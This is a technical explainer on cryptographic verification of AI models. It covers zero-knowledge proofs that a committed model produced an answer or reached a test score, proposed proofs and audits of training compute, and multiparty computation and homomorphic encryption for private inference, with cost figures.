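Proving a batch of 24 requests takes nearly four minutes, or about nine seconds of GPU time per request. Proving a full-length request on its own takes about one minute, so a user who wants a proof quickly needs more than six times as much GPU time as one who can wait. The proof is also thousands of times as large as the text it covers, which hardly matters for an auditor checking a few hundred answers but would matter for a chat service that sent a proof with every reply.

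The limit of 16 million requests probably comes from the commitment. Each hash-based proof of this kind reveals a few values from an encoded copy of the weights, and the random padding that hides the weights works only for a limited number of revealed values. One GPU would need more than four years to prove 16 million full-length requests, but a large service could receive that many in a day or less.

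Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running Maverick on eight H100s. Pogorelec puts the overhead per GPU at about 72 times across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. To prove everything, a provider would therefore need at least 70 GPUs for proofs for each one that serves users. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the baseline more exactly as prefill, the stage in which a server reads a whole text in one pass. Writing a token usually takes more GPU time than reading one, so the overhead for long answers would be lower than these figures.

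### What one FlashProve proof covers

A FlashProve proof shows that a model with the committed weights produced the tokens for one request, but it doesn't show the model's name or who made it. For Maverick, anyone with the public weights and suitable hardware can check this by computing the commitment and comparing it with the one in the proof. With a secret model, the user learns only that the same committed model is answering each time, unless someone has tied the commitment to something else, such as a test score.

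Providers also often add hidden instructions to a user's prompt. If the proof treats the whole input as public, the provider has to reveal these instructions. Song's own design commits to the hidden instructions along with the weights, so the provider can keep them secret but can't change them unnoticed.

Anthropic thinks a lab could use FlashProve to detect tampering with its servers, and a regulator could use it to check that a company serves only approved models. The regulator's check would need new rules, because the laws and codes surveyed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) set their compute thresholds for training and attach no duties to inference. A software company could also use FlashProve to prove that an advanced cybersecurity model had checked its code, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*. Сизов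 also reports that no lab, including Anthropic, plans to deploy FlashProve, which its developers present as intermediate progress.

### What the Lean proofs guarantee

A mistake in a proof system can be worse than having no proof, because a cheating provider could exploit the mistake to certify false answers. The FlashProve team therefore used Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the protocol has the three properties from the two-ball game: completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

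The release includes two verifiers. Lean guarantees that the slower one accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The faster one, written in C++, is for everyday use. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, which is good evidence that it is correct, but it could still have an error that the tests didn't trigger. A user with a lot at stake could run both.

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. People have to compare them by hand. The prover's code has not been formally verified. A bug in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, because soundness holds even against a malicious prover. But zero knowledge depends on the prover masking its messages properly, so a bug could leak information about the weights. The provider bears that risk, so companies with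 valuable weights have good reason to audit the prover before using it.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, did most of the work on FlashProve. According to 杨, Lean proofs make up 95.2% of the repository, at nearly 400 MB, while human experts set out six top-level security statements. Lean checks the steps of the proofs, so nobody has to read them. The risk is that a theorem is true but doesn't mean what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run some tests before they rely on AI-generated Lean code. Outside experts reviewing FlashProve could do the most good by examining the six statements and the definitions behind them.

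### Attestable's figures

Attestable, a start-up, made large claims before FlashProve did. On August 11, 2026, it announced $20 million in funding and wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible. We solved it." *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the technology company noze, examines Attestable's technical post. Attestable's figures are self-reported, and the company calls them alpha results.

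| | FlashProve | Attestable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 17 billion active parameters | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| Proving speed on one H100 | 111 tokens a second (24 requests) | 53 tokens a second (one text of 16,000 tokens) |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 4.6 to 8.3 MB |
| Checking time | 17 to 21 seconds | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
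| Can outsiders rerun it? | Yes, the code is public | No, as of August 12, 2026 |

The proving speeds are closer once model size is taken into account. Multiplying active parameters by tokens per second gives about 1.9 trillion for FlashProve and 1.6 trillion for Attestable, if Gemma uses all its parameters for every token. FlashProve therefore makes Attestable's speed more believable than it was in August. The longer texts, smaller proofs and much faster checks still need outside confirmation. As noze points out, Attestable's post does not name its proof system or analyze its soundness, so outsiders cannot tell how hard it would be to fool the verifier.

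### The model in the proof and the model in use

Song, an independent researcher, objects that the proofs from FlashProve and its predecessors apply to the wrong model. Providers serve their models in floating-point arithmetic because GPUs are fast at it, whereas the proofs cover an integer version. The two versions usually give the same output, but they can differ over long texts or when two tokens have almost the same score. For example, the served model might score "large" at 4.1203 and "big" at 4.1201, while the integer version ranks them the other way round. A provider that honestly sent "large" then couldn't prove that its model produced it.

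An honest provider that failed to produce a proof would look as if it were cheating. Song adds that these failures leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden intermediate results, and someone who sends enough queries can learn about those results from the pattern of failures.

A provider could avoid both problems by serving the integer version to its users. It would then have to accept any loss of speed and quality, and large providers have spent several years tuning their software for floating-point arithmetic. The loss matters little when testing a model in a laboratory, but it may be serious for a service with millions of users.

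Attestable takes an approach in between, proving operations such as softmax in floating point but converting matrix products to 8-bit integers. Song's system, FlashProve-Next, does not change the provider's software and proves only randomly chosen pieces of the run, with a permitted rounding error for each. As a result, at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the committed computation and the guarantee would not apply. Song also leaves part of the zero-knowledge argument open for the fastest version. That version needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof about a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

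### Certifying a test score

The same technique can certify a test result. South and colleagues showed how to attach a proof to a developer's published score for accuracy, bias or safety.

The developer runs the model on a public set of test questions and makes a proof of inference for each answer. All the proofs contain the same hash of the weights. Anyone can check the proofs and score the answers, which confirms that one fixed model achieved that score without revealing its weights. In the scheme's current form, the proofs do reveal the general type of model.

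The developer must then decide how much to publish. Releasing every answer is simplest and lets others look for problems the developer didn't mention. In a facial recognition test, for example, they could compare the error rates for different groups of people. But a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. Alternatively, the developer can publish a further proof that checks all the others and reveals only the final score. This protects the developer better, but a good average can then hide poor results for some groups.

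South and colleagues tie the model in use to the certified score by letting users challenge any later answer. The provider must then prove that a model with the same hash could have produced that answer from that input. Each challenge covers one answer, so most answers need no proof. Users can choose which answers to challenge at random or when something looks suspicious. The provider has to keep a record of each run, including any random numbers, and the two sides must agree on how much rounding error to allow.

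South and colleagues tested the method on small models, from linear regression and random forests to image classifiers. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, the full set of proofs took up less than 100 MB. The largest language model they tested was nanoGPT, a small model in the style of GPT-2, which they ran on a sample of programming problems. Each token needed its own proof, but the prover could generate the proofs in parallel once the model had written the full answer.

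FlashProve's figures suggest that this would now be practical for much larger models. One H100 would take about two and a half hours to prove a test with 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each, including the answers. After downloading nearly 19 GB, a checker with 24 threads could verify the proofs in about 15 minutes, one per thread at a time, if the threads did not slow one another down. A developer certifies a score once per model, so a 70-fold overhead matters much less than in daily service. The limit of 1,024 tokens is the greater obstacle, because many current tests give the model long documents or let it work through hundreds of steps.

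A proof of this kind also does not hide the questions from the developer, who needs them to run the model. Auditors who must keep their questions secret need a different arrangement, such as the enclave in which outside organisations tested Google's Gemini.

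## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

Some AI rules apply to how a developer trained a model, which a certified test score of the finished model doesn't show. The EU AI Act, for example, treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators rely on developers' own figures. A proof of training could confirm such a figure without revealing the model or its data.

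So far, researchers have produced proofs of training only for small models and for single steps in the fine-tuning of larger ones. A design from June 2026 would work for the largest models by checking random samples of a training run, but no one has built it.

### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Allen and colleagues consider training substantially harder to prove than inference because it takes far longer, often involves randomness, and carries results from one step to the next. A model with a single weight can illustrate one training step. It multiplies its input by the weight, which is currently 2, so for an input of 3 it outputs 6, but the correct output is 9.

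1. In the forward pass, the model calculates 2 × 3 = 6, which is 3 too low. A common measure of the error is half the square of the difference, here 4.5.
2. In the backward pass, the training software works out how the error would change if the weight changed. This slope, called the gradient, is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error.
3. In the update, the software moves the weight a small way in that direction. If it moves by a tenth of the gradient, the new weight is 2.9.

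The output is now 8.7, and the error has fallen to 0.045. A proof of inference covers only the forward pass, but a proof of training has to cover all three parts. In a language model, each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, so a training step takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

The next step starts from 2.9, so a false result in one step affects every later step. A large run can have millions of steps, and the proof has to link them all. The weights also change at every step, so a training run would need a new commitment after each update, while FlashProve can reuse one commitment for millions of requests.

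Training software sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data at random. The proof has to fix these random choices in advance, or the developer could pick convenient ones afterwards.

Large training runs use thousands of chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. The chips may add up their partial results in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. These differences build up, so a verifier who repeated an honest run with the same code and data would get different weights. Developers can avoid this by forcing the chips to add in a fixed order, but this slows training.

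### Checking a training record

Before anyone could prove training in zero knowledge, researchers looked for ways to check a record of it, and in 2021 they proposed "proof of learning" to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout the run. A verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and accepts the record if the results roughly match. Later papers showed that people could forge records that passed.

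Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for governments based on a similar idea. Software on each AI chip would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and log a hash of it. It would do this at random moments so that the owner could not load harmless weights just before each copy. An inspector would later read the hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for each one. The two sides would check the record on a cluster they both trusted, with no outside connection, so the inspector would never see the raw data.

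Shavit estimated how many inspections this would take in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching any training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. About 232 inspectors could do that, compared with the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The plan also needed records that developers could not forge. Zero-knowledge proofs were too slow for this, and Shavit left it as an open problem.

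Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested a partial solution. It uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For each text, they calculated a memorisation score:

*score = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on this text*

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a lower loss than expected suggests that the model has seen the text. In experiments, this effect, averaged over a batch of data, peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the batch and then slowly faded. A verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data that the developer claims to have used just before it.

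The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The pattern also appeared in Pythia, a family of public models, and was clearer in the version with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million. Checking 1% of the data took 1.3% of the computing used for the original training, not counting any segments that the verifier reran.

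These tests exposed records that joined two separate runs, included invented checkpoints, or listed data the model was never trained on. Unlisted training data is harder to find, because a verifier can't test for a text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of computer code to one segment, rerunning part of the training revealed the difference. But a verifier can realistically rerun only a few segments, and smaller additions would go undetected. The method therefore can't show that a model was never trained on a particular copyrighted book.

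Choi and colleagues also made it harder to invent a second dataset that leads to the same model. The developer has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing even one record changes the hash, so the starting weights and data order no longer match the checkpoints.

All of this requires the verifier to see the data, the weights and the code. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* describes a scheme with the same requirement, in which an auditor repeats the training and both sides store their weights in Merkle trees. If the final weights differ, the two sides compare their weights at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of the half where the disagreement began, and so on until they find the first disputed step. A run of 100,000 steps needs at most 17 comparisons. The auditor still has to pay for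 a second training run, which few could afford for a large model.

### Proofs that cover each step

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep its data and weights secret even from the auditor. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues defined what such a proof should guarantee and built one for logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no questions. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), their method takes an hour for the commitment and ten minutes for the proof on a model with about 1,000 weights.

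*zkDL* (2023) extended proofs of training to neural networks. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), let the developer decide during the run how many steps to take. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each step for an image model with about 10 million weights. At that rate, a run with as many steps as the GPT-2 experiment would take six months to prove. Each GPT-2 step would take longer, because GPT-2 is 12 times as large as the image model.

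ZkAudit, also from 2024, goes further by proving facts about the private training data. The developer first commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then choose a function, and the developer runs it on the committed data or weights and returns the result with a proof that it is correct. A photographer, for example, could ask whether any training image matches one of hers, and the developer could answer without showing her the rest. A function that checks only for exact copies would miss a cropped version, so she would need to choose the function carefully. For an image model with 3.5 million weights, each training step took 328 seconds to prove. The proofs were about 9 kB, and checking one took 6 milliseconds.

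Another system, Confidential-DPproof, certifies that a developer trained a model with differential privacy. It shows that the developer limited each record's influence and added the promised noise. Certification took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights.

The largest models in this line of work appear in proofs of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. A common method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so there is much less to prove. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that a system called VeriLoRA proves one LoRA step on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days on one GPU. That is slow but practical for a hospital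 or bank that has to show a regulator how it adapted a model.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about data. The developer commits to a policy that lists which records the developer may use and sets quotas for different kinds of records. If the developer swaps in a forbidden record, exceeds a quota or skips an update, it can't produce a valid proof. The auditor learns that the developer followed the policy but doesn't see the records.

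Proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the verifier needs to know which procedure the proof is about.

### Proving the result instead of the steps

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove that a finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, without proving the individual training steps.

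The model with one weight shows how this can work. Its error is smallest when the weight is 3, and the gradient at any weight w is 9 × (w − 3). If the developer proves that the gradient at its secret weight is −0.9, the verifier knows that the weight is 0.1 away from the best value, regardless of how many training steps the developer took.

This reasoning works only if the error is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point, as in many simple statistical models. The error of a large neural network has many low points, and a small gradient doesn't show which one the model is in. A proof about the final model also can't show how much computing the developer used to train it.

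Liang and colleagues follow a similar plan for language models. The developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses some texts, then proves how well the committed model predicts them. The developer can't have trained on those texts specially because it didn't know which ones the auditor would pick. Although Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, it doesn't show which data or procedure produced the model. It is closer to the certified test scores of South and colleagues, but with questions that the developer sees only after committing to the model.

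The proofs take an estimated 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, however long the training was. Liang and colleagues got this figure by adding up separate timings of the main operations on artificial data, and did not time a complete proof. Committing to the weights would take about another half hour.

| System | What the proof covers | Number of weights | Proving time |
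|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A training run | About 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| Confidential-DPproof | A run with differential privacy | 41,000 | About 100 hours |
| ZkAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on one text | 13 billion | About 2 minutes (sum of parts) |

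### A design for the largest models

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang want to prove the training of models with hundreds of billions of weights. Their design keeps the cost down by recording commitments throughout the run and proving only the parts that an auditor picks at random:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to three things: a specification of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor publishes a commitment to a secret random number.
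2. The auditor picks some records from the dataset. The developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This shows that the committed procedure really runs on the developer's machines.
3. During training, the GPUs calculate Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes them in a chain of hashes, so that it can't change or reorder them later.
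4. Devices on the network cables, called taps, hash the data that passes between machines.
5. The auditor signs the end of the chain and then reveals the random number, which determines the steps, layers and values to check.
6. For each of these, the developer loads the saved weights, repeats the calculation and proves that the results match both the Merkle roots and the hashes from the taps.

Because of the auditor's commitment, the developer can't tell during training which steps it will have to prove, and the auditor can't change the selection after seeing the record.

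The taps provide a check on the developer, which supplies all the other records and could otherwise publish consistent commitments for a run that never took place. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the taps and installs them on the cables. In the weaker version, the developer's network cards hash the traffic and sign the results, which is easier to set up but requires trusting the cards' manufacturer. Neither version covers traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

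The specification stays private, unlike in earlier proofs of training. The auditor sees only its hash, and a public program executed inside the proof checks the training run against the specification.

### Proving the GPU's own arithmetic

Most earlier systems prove computations on an integer version of the model. Peigné and colleagues accept this for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show that the GPUs performed a particular series of operations. Their proof therefore has to reproduce the GPUs' floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding.

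A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. For example, 6.5 is +1.625 × 2². The proof treats these parts as integers and checks that each multiplication, addition and rounding follows the standard rules. Checking one multiplication together with its addition takes about 90 equations.

The proof recalculates randomly chosen entries of each matrix product in the same order as the GPU did. It can't use Freivalds' test, because that test's two calculations would round differently and an honest developer would fail. Checking 4,605 entries would almost certainly expose a result in which at least 1% of the entries were wrong, but it could easily miss a few isolated errors.

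### What the proof would cost

Peigné and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B. They think a proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification.

These are estimates from a design, and the team has not tested the whole system. Most of the overhead comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. The team measured this slowdown, but on a model with 7 billion weights, using eight GPUs. It was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for 8,192 tokens.

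If the developer kept only recent weights, storage needs would be modest for a large data centre. One copy takes up 810 GB, so 100 copies would need 81 TB. Keeping a copy from each of 100,000 steps would take a thousand times as much. If the developer deleted older copies, the auditor would have to check them first, or the developer would have to recreate them exactly from occasional checkpoints.

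*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and others, gave a far higher estimate, which Peigné and colleagues cite as about 500,000 times the cost of training. Much of the difference arises because the new design proves less. Under that design, proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. If a $100 million run has 100,000 steps, each step costs $1,000, so proving a step would cost about 14 times as much as running it. The team's example budget of $326,000 covers only ten such proofs, along with thousands of smaller checks.

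FlashProve, which came out five months after the design, suggests that 500,000 is now also too high an estimate for a complete proof. It proves inference for roughly 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model, and a backward pass consists mostly of the same kind of matrix products. If the same multiple applies to training, a complete proof of a $100 million run would cost $7 billion to $9.5 billion. No developer would pay that, so sampling would still be necessary. FlashProve uses integers, and proving floating-point training would probably cost more.

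### What the design leaves out

The design covers only the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out several things that developers of leading models now do:

- **Mixture-of-experts models:** the proof would also have to cover the choice of weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are of this type, like Llama 4 Maverick.
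- **Reinforcement learning:** the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the developer can't commit to the training data in advance.
- **Runs across several data centres:** different companies may control the cables between them, which makes it harder for one auditor to install taps.

Peigné and colleagues believe they can add these later without starting again. They are less sure about proving the backward pass, which they call the riskiest of their 13 open problems. When they wrote, nobody had done it for a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a model with just a million weights. If that turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

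Hardware faults also make it difficult to prove how a model was trained. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without warning, and a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would probably have between 100 and 1,000 such errors. An auditor can't tell these errors from deliberate tampering, so an honest developer could fail a check, and a dishonest one could blame a failed check on the hardware.

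Work on the design has continued on a small scale. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes a grant of about $8,000 a month, for four to twelve months, for a researcher on the project. The first goal is to prove limits on training compute, and other team members are to build prototypes. According to the researcher's proposal, if the project fails, the most likely reason is that the secure protocols are all too expensive and the affordable ones are open to attack.

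*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes network taps and random samples, but the preferred check is to rerun the samples on computers with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are the "plan B", in case they mature enough to become the better option.

### Checking a compute threshold

A regulator could use such a system to check training against the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training a dense model takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 million tokens per step uses about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations in each step.

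Suppose it commits before training to a limit of 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Each step's proof would include a running total:

*total after this step = total after the previous step + operations in this step*

The proof is valid only if the total is within the limit. The developer would reach the limit after 1.5 million steps and could not produce a valid proof for the next one. The regulator would learn that the run stayed within the limit, but not the model's design or the dataset's contents.

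A developer that wanted to hide some of its compute could train a larger model, use more data or take more steps than it declared. Peigné and colleagues argue that each of these is easy to detect:

- A larger model has more weights, so its Merkle tree has the wrong shape, which a single check would reveal.
- Undeclared data is missing from the committed dataset. If the developer used twice as much data as it declared, half of the checks would fail, and seven random checks would expose it with 99% probability. For 10% more data, the auditor would need 49.
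- Extra steps create extra traffic between machines, which the taps would count.

The estimated cost of these checks is $15,000 to $25,000 per run. Other claims are harder to prove, such as a developer's promise that no more than 1% of its data deals with dangerous biology, as judged by a public classifier. An auditor would have to run the classifier on many random records inside the proof, and the developer could look for harmful texts that the classifier misses.

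The compute total also depends on whether the run started from untrained weights. A commitment to the starting weights fixes them but doesn't show that they were untrained. A developer could do half of the training in private, commit to the resulting weights as its starting point and declare only the second half. Peigné and colleagues leave this problem for a later version. Choi and colleagues' method could prevent it by requiring the developer to generate the starting weights from a hash of the dataset with a public formula, which rules out weights from an earlier run.

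Even then, the total would cover only what the taps record, not a second run on undeclared chips. It would also leave out reinforcement learning, an increasingly important part of training. Until the design covers that stage, a regulator could use it to prove that a model had passed the threshold, but not that a model had stayed below it.

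## Can several parties compute on data or weights that none of them reveals?

Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption let several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own secrets, whereas a developer that proves how it trained or ran a model holds all the secrets itself. Adding up secret numbers with these methods takes very little computation, and employers in Boston have done it with payroll data since the 2010s. Running a language model this way is far harder. The largest that researchers have run have about 13 billion weights, and one with 7 billion took about five minutes to write a single token.

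### Adding numbers in shares

Suppose two AI companies have counted how often users asked their models for help with a certain kind of cyberattack. One counted 6 cases and the other 9. A regulator wants the total, but neither company wants to reveal its own count. They ask a university and an accounting firm to do the sum.

Each company splits its count into two shares that add up to the count modulo 101, which means sums wrap around at 101. The company with 6 cases draws 73 at random as its first share. The other share must be 34, because 73 + 34 = 107, which wraps around to 6. The company sends 73 to the university and 34 to the accounting firm. The other company does the same with its count of 9, splitting it into 90 and 20.

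The university can't learn anything about the count from the 73, no matter how much computing power it has. For every possible count from 0 to 100, exactly one second share would fit, and all of these shares are equally likely.

The university adds its two shares and gets 163, which wraps around to 62. The firm adds 34 and 20 and gets 54. The regulator adds 62 and 54 and gets 116, which wraps around to 15, the right total. Real systems use a number far larger than 101, so totals don't wrap around by accident.

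### Why multiplication needs messages

Most of a language model's computation is multiplication. Suppose 6 is now a number from a user's prompt (x) and 9 is a secret weight (y). Their product is (73 + 34) × (90 + 20), which includes the terms 73 × 20 and 34 × 90. Neither party can calculate these terms alone, because the university has 73 but not 20, and the firm has 34 but not 90.

The cryptographer Donald Beaver published a solution in 1991. Before the calculation starts, the university and the firm receive shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. These three numbers are a Beaver triple. The two then tell each other their shares of x − a and y − b, so both learn these differences. Since a and b are random and secret, the differences reveal nothing about x and y. The product follows from

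*x × y = c + (x − a) × b + (y − b) × a + (x − a) × (y − b)*

Both now know the differences, so the rest is addition and multiplication by known numbers, which each can do on its own shares. With a = 4 and b = 6, the numbers are:

| | University's share | Firm's share | Combined, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 73 | 34 | 6 |
| y | 90 | 20 | 9 |
| a | 60 | 45 | 4 |
| b | 30 | 77 | 6 |
| c | 11 | 13 | 24 |
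| x − a | 13 | 90 | 2 |
| y − b | 60 | 44 | 3 |
| x × y | 55 | 100 | 54 |

For example, the university computes 11 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 60 + 2 × 3 = 257, then subtracts 202 to get its 55. Only one of the two parties adds the 2 × 3 term.

Each triple can be used only once. If the two parties used the same a for two secrets, the published differences would reveal how far apart the secrets were. Running a model therefore requires a very large number of triples. Jandali and colleagues explain that a trusted dealer or a setup protocol can produce them in advance.

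The parties can do all the multiplications in a matrix product with one exchange of messages, but softmax and similar operations need many exchanges in sequence. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) find in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that these operations take up most of the running time under multiparty computation, whereas matrix products take up most of it in ordinary inference. Some systems handle softmax and similar operations with garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao invented. One party encrypts the truth table of every logic gate in a circuit, and the other can decrypt only the rows that match the inputs.

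### Collusion and cheating

If the university and the accounting firm compare shares, they can add 73 and 34 to recover the secret, and the companies may never find out. The companies have to trust that at least one of the two will refuse. Adding more parties makes it less likely that all of them collude, but it slows the computation. In tests on small models, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds, not counting network delay.

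When the shares simply add up to the secret, one missing share also stops the calculation. Shamir's secret sharing avoids this by encoding the secret in a curve and giving each party a point on it. If the curve is a straight line and the secret is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis, any two points reveal the secret, but a single point reveals nothing about it. Five parties could each hold one point, and any two could recover the secret, whether they were authorized to or were colluding.

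Cryptographers distinguish parties who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can ("semi-honest") from parties who may do anything ("malicious"). In the sum above, a malicious accounting firm could send 55 instead of 54, and the regulator would get 16 and have no reason to doubt it.

A common defence is to share each secret twice, once as it is and once multiplied by a random key that nobody knows. To add 1 to the total undetected, a firm must also add the key to the multiplied version, so it has to guess the key. Modulo 101, it would guess correctly about once in 101 attempts. Real systems use much larger numbers, so it would practically never succeed. The defence adds considerable work, and Das and colleagues found that most systems for language models assume semi-honest parties. The defence also can't stop a firm from entering a false count.

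### Calculating with encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, one party can do the whole calculation, so there is no group that might collude. A toy version with a secret key of 1,001 can encrypt the digits 0 to 9. To encrypt 3, the owner adds a random multiple of the key (5,005) and a random multiple of 10 as noise (20), which gives a ciphertext of 5,028. To decrypt it, the owner divides by 1,001, takes the remainder (23) and keeps its last digit, 3.

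An encryption of 2 might be 8,008 + 30 + 2 = 8,040. Someone without the key can now calculate with the two ciphertexts:

- **Addition:** 5,028 + 8,040 = 13,068. The remainder is 55, which decrypts to 5.
- **Multiplication:** 5,028 × 8,040 = 40,425,120. The remainder is 736, which decrypts to 6.

Without the noise, every encryption of 0 would be a multiple of 1,001, and an attacker could find the key by looking for a common divisor. But the noise grows with every operation, from 20 and 30 in the original ciphertexts to 730 in their product. If someone multiplies the product by 5,028 again, the remainder should be 736 × 23 = 16,928. That is more than 1,001, so it wraps around to 912, which decrypts to 2 instead of the correct digit, 8.

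Craig Gentry's solution in 2009 was bootstrapping. The owner gives the server an encrypted copy of the key, and the server runs the decryption procedure on encrypted numbers. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message with less noise, without revealing the message or the key to the server. Bootstrapping works only if the decryption procedure is short enough to finish before its own noise grows too large.

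### Approximate arithmetic for neural networks

Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a scheme from 2017 that treats the noise as a small rounding error, which neural networks tolerate well. Like quantisation, CKKS turns decimals into integers. At a scale of 100, 0.37 × 0.52 becomes 37 × 52 = 1,924. This product has a scale of 10,000, so rescaling divides it by 100 and rounds it to 19, which represents 0.19.

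Each rescaling uses up part of the ciphertext, so the server can do only a fixed number of multiplications in a row before it has to bootstrap. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) notes that bootstrapping is slow and adds error of its own. CKKS offsets some of this slowness by packing many numbers into one ciphertext, so that one operation acts on all of them. In *Cachemir* (2026), a system for encrypted text generation, each ciphertext has room for 32,768 numbers. Since the server can only add and multiply, it replaces functions such as softmax with polynomials that approximate them.

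The server could still run the wrong model unnoticed, because it can perform any calculation on the ciphertexts. A zero-knowledge proof could rule this out, but it would have to cover the encrypted calculation, which is thousands of times as large as the original.

### How fast encrypted language models run

| System | Method | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three semi-honest parties | LLaMA-7B | Not given here | About 5 minutes per token written |
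| BumbleBee | Two parties | LLaMA-7B | CPUs | About 8 minutes per token |
| MOAI | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | GPU | About 13 minutes for one token (sum of parts) |
| TurboFHE | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens |
| TurboFHE | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds to read 128 tokens |

PUMA was the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to check AI services. The BumbleBee figure comes from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which also reports network traffic of about 60 GB for BOLT and 285 GB for Iron, two older systems. The same paper reports an overhead of under 7% for secure enclaves, the faster alternative.

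The fastest results are for processing a prompt. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides how to divide an encrypted calculation among several GPUs. On one H100, it processes an encrypted prompt at about 0.7 seconds per token. Generating a response is slower because the model must finish each token before starting the next.

*MOAI* (2026) lists the time for each operation in one of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B when the input is a single token. The times add up to about 24 seconds. Matrix products take about three quarters of that, so softmax and similar operations do not always take the most time.

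Such figures are hard to compare. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had directly comparable results. The systems in the other pairs differed in what they kept secret, which parties had to be trusted, or whether their results included the setup. The review also cites an estimate that encrypted inference takes roughly 10,000 times as long as ordinary inference. FlashProve's overhead for proving an answer is about a hundredth of that, so proving that a secret model produced an answer is now much faster than hiding the question from the computer that runs the model.

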